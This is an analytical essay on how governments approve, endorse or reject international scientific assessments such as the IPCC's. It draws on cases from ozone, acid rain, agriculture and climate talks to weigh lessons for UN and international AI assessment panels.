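EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises a UN press release, describes a draft that affirms the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI and addresses support for the panel and the Global Dialogue. Russia's deputy UN representative, Dmitry Chumakov, told Russian state media that the countries backing the draft wanted a digital future without dictates from a few states and corporations. Алешин (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по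 ИИ*, also reports that the draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries.

Few of the 57 countries that opposed the Russian draft can have objected to the panel's existence, because only two countries had voted against appointing its members in February. Japan, one of the panel's three government donors, voted against the draft. The other two donors belong to the European Union, which also objected to it.

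Their reasons were largely procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. That process was probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues. A country that shapes the terms of that review gains some influence over the panel without changing its reports. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said that the vote showed a lack of consensus. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia denied that it was creating duplicate processes.

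Some countries outside the Western group had reservations too. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

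## How do governments approve climate and biodiversity assessments?

Governments must agree on the wording of the IPCC's summaries, but not on the wording of either AI assessment. Reaching agreement is slow, and sometimes a finding is left out of a summary as a result.

### From outline to final draft

The IPCC works in cycles of about seven years. In each cycle, three working groups report on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and mitigation (how to cut emissions). A synthesis report follows. An assessment takes 782 authors, 66,000 journal articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to the 2025 study *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*.

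Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), invited experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide in plenary whether to commission the report, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Because governments settle at the start what the chapters will cover, *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (2018) goes a little too far in describing the IPCC process as scientifically independent except in its final stage. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, recounts that when governments agreed the outline of the fifth assessment, the larger emitters resisted any heading that would let authors analyse the division of countries into developed and developing.

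Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. The bureau of each working group, a committee that governments elect, selects from the nominees and can add people nobody nominated. Each team should normally include at least two authors from developing countries.

The authors write a first draft, and other experts usually have eight weeks to review it. Experts and governments then review the second draft at the same time, for at least eight weeks, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Two to four review editors per chapter oversee how the authors respond. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

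The summary for policymakers gets an extra round of review, in which governments comment in writing on the final draft and the authors revise it again before the delegates meet. Not every government has the staff for this. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, about 32% of the developing and transition countries that replied had not reviewed any reports from two whole assessment cycles, compared with 12.5% of developed countries.

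### Approve, adopt and accept

The IPCC (2024) calls all three of these acts "levels of endorsement". They differ in how closely governments look at the words.

| Act | Applies to | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Summary for policymakers | Discuss and agree on the text line by line |
| Adopt | The longer part of the synthesis report | Discuss and agree on the text section by section |
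| Accept | The full report of a working group | Agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through the lines |

Governments approve only the summary of an IPCC working group's report, which is about 30 pages long. They accept the full report, which runs to more than 1,000 pages, but do not approve it.

Governments approve the summary first and accept the full report afterwards. The authors may then change the chapters where necessary to keep them consistent with the summary, and must list the changes in writing. These changes should be small, since the summary already has to match the chapters. But under this rule, wording that governments won in the summary can end up in the scientific chapters.

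An approval session lasts about five days. Staff project the text on a screen, the authors sit on the podium to explain it, and delegates raise their country's flag to speak. The first few sentences can take hours because every delegation has a view on the introduction. When the discussion stalls, the chair sends the delegates who disagree into a "contact group" or a smaller "huddle" with the authors. The last session often runs through the night.

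### Who can stop a sentence

On paper, no single government can block an IPCC report. Under the Principles of the IPCC (2013), governments are to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail, they explain their differing views, which are recorded on request. In 2018, governments approved the summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming even though the United States refused to endorse its findings (Bose and Raman, 2018, *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*).

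A delegation that keeps objecting into the final night often gets its way, because the chair needs agreement and is running out of time. Hughes describes delegations raising objection after objection, reopening passages that everyone had settled, or skipping a huddle and then disputing the wording it produced.

The authors can also reject a proposed wording if they judge that it doesn't fit the underlying report. A government can therefore get an accurate sentence removed much more easily than it can get an inaccurate one added. In 2007, for example, China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, but the published summary still says "very likely".

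A fairly small group does the work of approval. On average, 111 governments have attended the session that approves the synthesis report, and most send one delegate, who cannot be in the plenary and a contact group at the same time. Hughes used an independent bulletin's records to count who spoke in the three working group sessions of the sixth assessment. The European Union and its members made 24% of the interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

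### The figures that disappeared in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary of the fifth assessment. The draft contained figures showing greenhouse gas emissions by region and by income group.

This was delicate because governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had required a fixed list of developed countries to cut emissions. Many of those countries now preferred to classify countries by income, which would put China in a middle group whose emissions were growing fast. Some developing countries with growing economies wanted to keep the old division.

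The disagreement had already appeared in the written comments. One was a complaint that the draft left out the role of Asian coal in driving up global emissions. The Chinese government complained that the draft stressed total emissions in recent years and neglected historical emissions per person. Both complaints were largely about which accurate numbers to show, and the authors could not settle that by pointing to the chapters, which contained plenty of both kinds.

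A contact group met over three days and failed to agree, so the figures and the paragraphs about them were deleted. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, count three deleted figures, with ten panels in total, while Hughes reports four figures. The section on international cooperation also shrank from 677 words to 233.

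Governments accepted the full report with the data still in it, so nobody suppressed the finding. The deletion still mattered. Authors told Hughes that ministers and journalists use the summary, and that hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students reads a whole chapter.

### What approval does to a text

Mach and colleagues studied how and why summaries change during government review and approval. For all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, including the one from Berlin, they compared the draft that governments received with the approved version.

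All eight summaries had grown, by between 17% and 53%. The average summary in the fifth assessment went from 8,309 words to 10,518. In six of the eight, the authors and governments deleted no more than 17 words for every 100 they added. They deleted 47 for every 100 in the 2007 summary on impacts and 33 in the 2014 summary on mitigation, and the sessions for both were unusually tense.

The researchers also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts by purpose. The authors had made 598 of them before the session, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288 came out of the session. Policy relevance rose from 6% of the purposes behind the earlier changes to 15% of those behind the session's changes, while scientific rigour fell from 18% to 10%.

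The study also tested the common complaint that approval makes the summaries unreadable. On several measures, they were about as readable as professionally edited summaries from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, though most used more abstract wording. Approval made some summaries easier to read and others harder.

One reason for caution is that the researchers were partly assessing their own work. Christopher Field, one of the four, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary on impacts. They say their classification relied on their "deep familiarity" with the changes, which gave them knowledge outsiders lacked but also a reason to see the changes as improvements.

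A word count also cannot show whether a statement got weaker. During the approval of the 2022 mitigation summary, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to sentences about reducing emissions. Unabated fossil fuels are those burned without capturing the carbon dioxide, so adding the word to a sentence about phasing out fossil fuels makes it longer but weaker, because it no longer covers power stations with capture equipment. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted it to be too long to circulate widely.

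### Dilution or ownership?

Critics say that government approval waters findings down. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* (2016), co-written by a lead author of the IPCC's health chapter, suggests that authors may start to avoid clear statements after repeated rounds of critical comments. This is an insider's impression of the whole review process, not a measurement, but it is plausible. Comparing drafts would not reveal this kind of dilution, because the clear statements would be missing from every draft.

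The carbon budget, however, survived government opposition. It rests on the finding that warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, which implies a limit on how much more they can emit. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea passed through the IPCC, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it at the 2013 session on physical science. It was among the most controversial topics there and reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The IPCC authors had heard rumours of the opposition and prepared for it. By Mach and colleagues' count, the passage on cumulative emissions grew by 90% during the process, to 275 words.

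The carbon budget is an unwelcome finding for an oil exporter, but it describes the climate, whereas the figures cut in Berlin sorted countries into groups that might have to pay. Two cases do not prove a rule, but governments seem to dilute findings most when they concern which countries are responsible. If governments approved an AI assessment this way, they would probably be more likely to weaken or remove the UN Panel's figures on how many leading models and how much computing power the United States and China have than its account of what the models can do.

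Defenders reply that approval gives governments ownership of the findings. The IPCC says that governments' endorsement underpins the authority of its reports, and Mach and colleagues write of "joint ownership" by scientists and governments. However, Mach and colleagues' study examined texts and did not test whether governments behaved differently afterwards. Ownership also does not automatically spread from a delegation to the rest of the state. British delegates have been among the most active at the IPCC for decades, yet British parliamentarians still underestimate how urgently global emissions need to peak. Approval more reliably produces sentences that delegates cannot easily dispute at the next climate negotiation, because they or their colleagues agreed to them.

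### How IPBES differs

IPBES, the biodiversity body, began work in 2012 and borrowed most of this procedure. Its written rules are just as strict, as they also define approval as line-by-line discussion, and governments accept the chapters in the same way.

IPBES differs from the IPCC mainly in the steps before approval. It has no permanent working groups, so one plenary of all its members deals with every report. A panel of 25 experts, five from each UN region, oversees the science and selects the authors, most of whom must be government nominees. IPBES also draws on the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities, much of which has never appeared in a journal.

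### Two bodies without line-by-line approval

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It requires member governments to review their controls at least every four years using current evidence, and to convene expert panels for these reviews. There are now three panels, covering the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics.

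Governments tell the panels what to cover, and the experts write the reports. On the scientific panel, the authors and reviewers finalise the executive summary themselves. Governments receive the finished text and negotiate over the treaty at their own meetings. A country cannot edit a finding it dislikes, but it can argue that the finding should not lead to a new control.

The technology panel is allowed to go further than the IPCC. When a country asks for an exemption to keep using a banned substance, the panel's experts assess the request and recommend an answer, and governments decide. Governments have repeatedly tightened the treaty after receiving the panels' reports, so an assessment can have influence without government approval. But ozone was an easier problem than climate change, because a small number of companies made the chemicals and substitutes turned out to be affordable.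 Governments have also promised in the treaty to use the panels' reports.

The UN committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, is closer to a middle ground, since states choose who takes part but specialists agree on the text. The General Assembly set it up in 1955, amid alarm over fallout from nuclear tests, to assess the levels and effects of radiation. Each of its 31 member states appoints scientists to represent it. They go through the drafts together at a yearly session, and the agreed text then goes to the General Assembly, whose diplomats do not rewrite it.

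UNSCEAR also leaves recommendations to others. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body, uses UNSCEAR's findings to recommend dose limits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency turns these limits into safety standards. A government that objects to a stricter limit can raise this with the bodies that propose it, so it has less reason to dispute the science.

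### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The IPCC also needs consensus to decide when to publish its reports, and it has been deadlocked on this since January 2024. The deadlock began two years before the United States announced it was leaving the IPCC, so the American exit did not cause it.

Keating (2026) explains in *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief account of the standoff, that governments agreed in January 2024 to publish the synthesis report of the seventh assessment in 2029. But they could not agree on dates for the three working group reports that come before it. The dispute concerns the second "global stocktake", which ends at a climate summit in late 2028. In the stocktake, governments review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement before setting new national targets.

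The IPCC's 65th session, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, was the sixth to fail. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended it with four schedules still under discussion (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

| | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
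| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only the first and fourth schedules would deliver all three reports before the summit. Even those would miss most of the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028, so they would help ministers more than the experts who do the preparatory work.

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest supporters of later dates, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session. India says that scientists from developing countries need time to participate properly. Saudi Arabia points to overlapping reviews and the limited capacity of many governments. These concerns have some merit, since many poorer countries have not managed to review the drafts at all, and the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025. But Saudi Arabia, as an oil exporter, also has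 an obvious interest in a stocktake without a new mitigation report, and developing countries are not united. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing all three reports by April 2028, and an envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

Under the Principles, governments that cannot reach consensus on a procedural question can decide it under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow votes. They have kept seeking consensus instead, perhaps because a majority that imposed a timetable would still need the outvoted governments' agreement to approve the summaries.

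Some countries then objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour one timetable, and the Addis Ababa session ended without a budget for 2027. According to Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, the secretariat would have been unable to spend even the funds it already had.

The session resumed online on 1 December and ended early on 4 December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the schedule until they meet in Singapore in March. The IPCC's press release said that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called that claim "optimistic", even "misleading".

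Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session describes the budget as only partial, and Skea called it a "severe compromise". The dispute is supposed to be about whether developing countries can participate, but more than 30 African countries had warned before the session that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part online. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to.

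Skea had said in April that the reports could be published by the end of 2028 only if a decision was made before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted later dates have probably got them without persuading the others.

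## Why would the backing of many governments make a report more influential?

The usual justification for line-by-line approval, despite its drawbacks, is that governments are more likely to act on a report they have backed. Researchers have studied this mainly for environmental assessments. They have good evidence that taking part in an assessment can increase its influence, but much weaker evidence that formal approval of the text does.

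### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The standard account comes from a Harvard research project that produced *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) and later a book of case studies. The book's opening chapter, *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006), argues that sound science is only one of three things an assessment needs. People must find the assessment credible, meaning that they trust the science; salient, meaning that it bears on a decision they face; and legitimate, meaning that they think the process was fair and took their concerns into account.

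Each audience makes these judgments for itself, so one report can succeed with some readers and fail with others. An official in Nairobi might fully trust the 2026 Safety Report and still find little use for it, because her ministry is working on bias and privacy, which that edition leaves out. Clark and colleagues suggest that an assessment needs some minimum level of all three to have influence, and that even this does not guarantee it.

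Steps that raise one of the three often lower another. Governments may consider a summary more legitimate when they help write it, but scientists may trust it less if diplomats have removed figures, as they did in Berlin in 2014. Scope involves a similar trade-off. Pouget and colleagues point out that an AI assessment limited to the risks of advanced systems could frustrate countries that worry more about missing the economic benefits. A broader report would suit those countries better, but it would take longer to write and give governments more to disagree about.

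The Harvard researchers came to think that, in almost every case, the process around a report mattered more to its influence than its content did. This process included who collected the data, who argued over it, and who explained it to whom afterwards. The researchers had expected content to explain most of the differences in influence. If their conclusion is right, counting the governments listed at the front of a report is a poor way to predict its effect.

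The researchers chose their cases to explore ideas and left it to others to test the theory. The theory is also hard to disprove, because if a government ignores a report, one can always say afterwards that it must have found the report irrelevant or unfair. A proper test would measure how relevant and fair governments found a report before anyone knew whether it had influenced them.

### How endorsement could work

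Endorsement could increase a report's influence in several ways, and they depend on different acts by governments.

One reason, already familiar from the IPCC, is that a government will find it awkward to dispute a finding in a negotiation after accepting it. By contrast, a country that has only nominated an expert for an AI assessment can later reject any of the assessment's findings without contradicting itself. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a paper for people designing a similar panel on drug-resistant infections, describes how IPCC findings become part of climate talks. For example, the reports identified carbon dioxide and methane as gases that needed collective targets, and governments then negotiated over them. Under the Paris Agreement, the reports also count formally as the "best available science" when governments review their progress. But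 a government that expects others to quote a sentence back at it has good reason to fight that sentence during approval.

Officials also learn by taking part. One researcher told Hughes that commenting on drafts builds competence inside a government and creates some "ownership" of the result even before approval. A government that has to send one set of comments must also get its departments to agree on a position. These benefits depend on involvement, and most countries are not very involved. About 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend its plenary sessions, but only around 40 take an active part. Who attends also matters. Most national contacts work in environment or climate departments or in the weather service, and some have little power to coordinate the rest of their government.

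Government participation can bring in data and experts and reassure countries that would otherwise distrust the result. The first IPCC chair said that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply do not trust assessments" that their own people had no part in. A government can also cut off evidence. In 1985 Britain, which opposed strict controls on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, stopped paying for the Antarctic mission that had discovered the ozone hole. American chemical manufacturers, who wanted the question settled, paid for it instead. With AI, companies hold most of the important data, so a government's participation helps less unless its companies take part too.

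Government backing could plausibly make a report more influential because campaigners, opposition politicians and journalists can quote a text that their own government has backed, but the evidence for this is thin. Hughes reports that the IPCC writes short headline statements that are easy to pass on to ministers and the media, and that some parliaments discuss the reports. Both could happen because people trust the scientists, so they do not show that a government's approval added anything.

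Finally, when governments publicly endorse a report, each can see that the others accept the same facts. A government may be convinced that a danger is real and still do nothing because it doubts that others are convinced. Public endorsement could remove that doubt, but private briefings cannot, because no government knows what the others were told or what they concluded.

### An invented example

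An example with made-up numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a government loses 4 points by acting on a shared risk, but gains 10 if enough other governments act too. If too few do, it still loses the 4, and if it does not act, it gets 0. If *p* is the chance that enough others will act, the government's expected gain from acting is 10*p* − 4, so it acts only if it thinks that chance is at least 40%.

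| Situation | Benefit if enough others act | Estimated chance of success | Expected gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint endorsement | 10 | 30% | −1 |
| Joint endorsement | 10 | 60% | +2 |
| Joint endorsement, but one indispensable state does not act | 5 | 60% | −1 |

In the second row, the government changes its decision only because it has become more confident about the other governments. It has learned nothing new about the risk.

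In the third row, a state whose participation the others need stays out. They might need it because the main source of the risk is on its territory. Although the science in the report is as good as before, the benefit of acting falls to 5, so the government would now act only if it thought success at least 80% likely. The other endorsements together have brought its estimate to only 60%.

In the example, the state that doesn't endorse the report also takes no part in the action that follows. In practice, a state might refuse to endorse a report and still deal with the risk, or endorse it and do nothing. If it refuses but acts anyway, the benefit stays at 10.

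A bigger limit of the example is that a government that does not act gets nothing. In many shared problems it would still benefit, as a country that goes on using ozone-destroying chemicals does when everyone else stops. Suppose that a government gets the 10 whenever enough governments act, whether or not it is one of them. It then gains from acting only if its own contribution raises the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points, because 40% of 10 is 4, the amount it gives up by acting. If its contribution would raise the chance from 50% to 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.

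Most governments would wait. They already believe the risk is real, so a better account of it would not change their minds, but changing the costs and benefits of acting might. The Montreal Protocol did some of this with a fund to help poorer countries.

### What the ozone treaty shows

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of an assessment that worked. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the European Community led the opposition to controls and relied heavily on data from a few of its own chemical companies. He said the Americans once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer.

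In 1984 the American agencies NASA and NOAA began a joint study with partners including UN bodies, the German research ministry and the European Commission, so institutions on the reluctant side took part. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes of nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick calls an accepted common body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution". The study gave governments something other than the manufacturers' figures to argue from, although diplomats did not negotiate its wording.

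However, the common data did not prove that CFCs, the main chemicals at issue, were destroying the ozone layer. When governments signed the treaty in September 1987, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Most scientists still considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly. In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international panel reported a measurable loss over the northern hemisphere. That report cannot explain why governments signed the treaty, but it can help explain why they later extended the controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

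Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, thinks commercial interests explain much of the success of the ozone treaty. The United States had banned some uses of CFCs, mainly in spray cans, in 1977, and American producers complained that their European rivals now had an unfair advantage. An international treaty would put everyone under the same rules. Agreement was also easier because there were few producers and substitutes were cheap. In Grundmann's view, people who credit the treaty to scientists speaking "with one voice" overlook how easy the problem was to solve.

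Benedick's own testimony supports part of this. An American coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before the formal talks began. As a negotiator, Benedick also has some reason to remember the science and diplomacy as decisive. But American commercial interests do not explain why the European governments gave way, and a study that their own institutions had joined may have made the danger harder for them to dismiss. The history fits both explanations, and we cannot tell from one treaty how much each contributed.

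### Acid rain and the influence of powerful states

European governments negotiated over acid rain under a 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution. They used a computer model called RAINS, which combined the science with the costs of different ways of cutting pollution. IIASA, the institute near Vienna that built the model, says in *The RAINS Model* that RAINS was the first computer model at the centre of a major environmental negotiation, which led 35 countries to agree in 1994 to limit sulphur dioxide. It also says that governments could not have negotiated a later agreement on several pollutants without a model like RAINS. Both claims are IIASA's assessment of its own model.

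They had not all agreed that the model was neutral. In *Use of scientific inputs for environmental policymaking*, Castells and Funtowicz (1997) use Spain's experience in the talks to argue that such models are not simply neutral tools. *Separating analysis from politics* (1999) looks at "critical loads", the amounts of pollution that an ecosystem can take without harm. Critical-loads analysis contributed a good deal to policy, partly because people thought it less value-laden than the alternatives. Policymakers who wanted to move fast overlooked its politics and uncertainties. An assessment can evidently be influential because its users do not examine it too closely.

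Sulphur dioxide emissions have since fallen by more than 90% in most countries of the UN's European region, which includes North America, according to the Swedish research institute IVL. Nobody can credit all of that decline to an assessment. In Central and Eastern Europe, the assessments became more influential mainly because the politics around them changed. The political scientist Stacy VanDeveer, who studied those countries, suggests in *European Politics with a Scientific Face* that perhaps the main message officials there took from the assessments was where the big players planned to take European policy.

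This is good evidence that governments use assessments to work out what other governments will do, as in the invented example. It gives less support to the hope that the science itself persuades them. On this reading, officials on Europe's periphery paid attention because powerful states backed the work, and they would presumably have paid less attention if those states had withdrawn their support.

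Two other cases in the Harvard book point the other way. Assessments that concentrated on Europe and North America significantly influenced global talks about long-lived toxic chemicals, so an assessment can matter well beyond the region it covers. Officials and others in Poland and Bulgaria reacted differently to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned, and the chapter on this case attributes the difference to how the assessments were carried out, from data collection to the final report. This case comes closer than most of the evidence to isolating the effect of the process, although Poland and Bulgaria differed in many other ways.

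Assessments also have to keep winning over their audiences. Tuinstra, Hordijk and Kroeze (2006) argue in *Moving boundaries in transboundary air pollution co-production of science and policy* that the people running the acid rain assessments had to keep working to make them credible, legitimate and relevant to new audiences.

### Climate reports, approved and unapproved

Climate change provides examples of both kinds of report. In 1985, three years before the IPCC existed, an international assessment at Villach in Austria transformed how governments and others dealt with the subject, which several earlier assessments had failed to do. Like the ozone study, Villach was influential without a government approval procedure like the IPCC's.

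The IPCC's first report, in 1990, provided the common scientific basis for negotiating the UN climate convention of 1992. Hughes reasonably counts this as a success for the panel. But governments had already become interested in climate change, which is why they created the IPCC. The negotiations have also influenced the panel's work. The goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C came out of the negotiations, and IPCC scientists assessed it afterwards.

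Grundmann points out that climate scientists had a longer record of research than ozone scientists and a large international body to report their consensus, yet governments have done far less to cut greenhouse gas emissions than to protect the ozone layer. Governments approved that body's summaries, but many then did not make the cuts that their own temperature goals required.

Even the attention reports receive varies widely. Global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries, according to another chapter of the Harvard book. India has since become one of the most active countries at IPCC approval sessions. This shows that a government can gain influence over reports without being much influenced by them.

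Some effects of a report take years to appear. In Maine and Hawaii, projections of rising seas had little direct effect on how officials managed the coast, but they contributed to slower changes in how people approached the problem. A count of new laws in the first year would have missed this. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report is less than two years old, so it is early to conclude that it has had no effect, or that any particular endorsement made a difference.

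### Does backing only follow political will?

Many scholars of international relations doubt that assessments have much independent influence. As Clark and colleagues summarise this view, governments suspect each other of producing information to gain an advantage. They are therefore unlikely to let a foreign report change their minds when security or the economy is at stake. Both are at stake with AI. On this account, governments that already want to act commission an assessment, endorse it and then act, and the assessment gets credit for a decision they had already made.

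The historical cases cannot rule out the sceptics' view, because in most of them the governments that supported the science also had other reasons to act. The behaviour of reluctant governments is harder for the sceptics to explain. Saudi Arabia and others have fought over the wording of IPCC reports for decades, which they would have no need to do if they were certain to ignore the reports. They evidently think that an approved sentence can harm their interests.

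Support for an assessment also doesn't always mean support for action. In 1987 Benedick recommended that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate change, because he believed governments would respect its findings more. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental measures liked the idea too, because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups were wary of it for the same reason.

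Because the reports bind no one, they may also be easy to endorse, which would make broad backing weaker evidence that governments will act. In the invented example, joint endorsement raises a government's estimate that enough governments really intend to act from 30% to 60%. This happens if the chance of joint endorsement is 70% when enough of them intend to act and 20% when they do not. But if endorsing has no drawbacks, nearly every government may do it regardless, and the chances might be 90% and 80%. Joint endorsement then raises the estimate only to about 33%, short of the 40% the government needs.

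A failure to agree would be more informative. With the same 90% and 80%, the estimate falls from 30% to about 18% if the joint endorsement does not happen. So even when endorsement is too easy to give to persuade anyone, withholding it can still make other governments more pessimistic. How much more pessimistic depends on why they think it was withheld. If a state objects to the institution, or to a paragraph about its own industry, its refusal is weak evidence about whether it will deal with the risk.

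## What happened when major states refused or left earlier assessments?

When a major state has refused to endorse an assessment, the other governments have mostly carried on. In 2008, three countries declined to fully approve a report on agriculture. In 2018, four countries opposed "welcoming" a climate report that governments had already accepted at the IPCC. The United States stopped paying the IPCC in 2017, resumed a year later, and withdrew entirely over 2025 and 2026. These cases are hard to compare directly because the states withheld different kinds of support, and some refused only after the experts had finished their work.

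### The agriculture assessment of 2008

In April 2008, governments met in Johannesburg to approve the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD). It examined how farming knowledge and technology could reduce hunger and poverty, improve health and protect the environment. According to the library record for IAASTD's *Summary for decision makers of the global report* (2009), governments approved the summary "in detail", much as they do at the IPCC.

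IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary* lists 58 countries as approving the summary of the overall synthesis report, and Australia, Canada and the United States as not fully approving it. Britain is among the 58 but took a few months longer to decide (Ishii-Eiteman and Li Ching 2008, *The IAASTD Report*).

Australia, Canada and the United States recorded their objections in an annex, IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary*, rather than rejecting the assessment outright. Australia could not agree with "all assertions and options in the report". Canada wanted "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis" of some points. The United States had "specific and substantive concerns" about each of the reports and would not give them "unqualified endorsement". All three also called the work a useful or valuable contribution. Canada was blunter about the full synthesis report,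 citing "numerous areas of concern", including the policy suggestions, in IAASTD's *Reservations on Synthesis Report*.

The American objections to individual passages are more informative, because several concern trade and intellectual property. The United States wanted a sentence acknowledging that opening farm markets to foreign competition "can offer economic benefits", although it can do lasting harm in countries without basic institutions. It and Canada also asked for a sentence about helping poor countries "adjust and benefit from liberalized trade". All three countries are large farm exporters, so their governments had an interest in how the report described free trade, though they may still have been right about its balance. China agreed with the United States that one section was neither balanced nor comprehensive, and Britain noted that "food sovereignty" has no international definition.

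The three governments that withheld full approval had already helped shape the text in negotiations. Canada said "a process of compromise" had improved the summary considerably. Some of the approved wording may therefore have been a concession to these governments.

The other governments approved the summary anyway, and the disputed passages stayed in. Readers can compare them with the wording the United States preferred, which serves readers better than the deletion of the disputed emissions figures in Berlin. The assessment's volume on North America and Europe also went ahead. IAASTD lists ten governments that accepted it, but Canada and the United States did not fully accept it.

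It is much harder to say whether the reservations made the assessment less influential. Australia promised to use the report when considering its future priorities, but this does not show that it did. IAASTD was also a one-off exercise, with no permanent body to update it and no treaty negotiations to draw on its findings, as the climate talks draw on the IPCC's. If governments made little use of it afterwards, these differences would explain that at least as well as the three missing approvals.

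### The dispute over one word at Katowice

In 2015, countries at the annual conference of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) invited the IPCC to report on what 1.5°C of warming would mean. The IPCC's member governments accepted the report in October 2018, and the UNFCCC conference in Katowice, Poland, had to respond to it that December.

Paul Watkinson, who chaired the convention's committee on science, proposed text saying the committee "noted" the report. The Maldives, speaking for small island states, wanted "welcomed" instead. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018) lists the European Union, Canada, South Africa, the group of least developed countries and many others as supporting the change, and Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia as opposing it.

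The United States was ready to accept text that "noted" the IPCC report. REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018) transcribes its delegate's statement that the IPCC's acceptance of the report "does not imply endorsement of the specific findings" by the United States. *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report* quotes the State Department's reason for not welcoming the report, which was that "that would denote endorsement". Russia was happy to welcome the authors' work but saw no need to welcome the report itself.

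Three of the four had given the IPCC very little money. The donor table in the budget document from IPCC (2025), which goes back to 1989, has no entry for Kuwait and shows 16,500 Swiss francs (CHF) from Saudi Arabia, all before 2010. Russia's only contribution is a pledge of CHF 300,000, made in the year of the dispute. The fourth, the United States, has been by far the largest donor.

After a huddle of more than an hour, Watkinson offered a compromise that "welcomed the efforts of the IPCC experts". The European Union, the Maldives, Ethiopia and a group of Latin American countries rejected it as too weak. The committee adopted no text and postponed the matter until June 2019. The opponents would have accepted "noted", so the committee failed to agree partly because the report's supporters preferred no text to a weak one.

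A week later, the full conference agreed on compromise wording. According to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), it welcomed the "timely completion" of the IPCC's report, thanked the IPCC for work "reflecting the best available science", and invited countries to use the report in their negotiations. This wording avoided welcoming the findings, but the invitation to use the report was arguably more valuable to the island states than the word "welcome", which they had fought for.

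The opponents did better in June, when the committee met in Bonn. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Bonn climate talks*, reports that Saudi Arabia, with support from Iran and input from Russia and the United States, tried to add paragraphs about "scientific knowledge gaps". Saudi Arabia also rejected two workshops on how countries should respond to the 1.5°C goal. The final text called the report the best available science and left out the emphasis on uncertainty, but it gave the findings no formal place in future talks. BBC News' *UN climate talks* notes that the final text also left out the emissions targets that researchers considered vital. Countries "did not engage in substantive discussions" of the IPCC's findings, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–27 June 2019* (2019).

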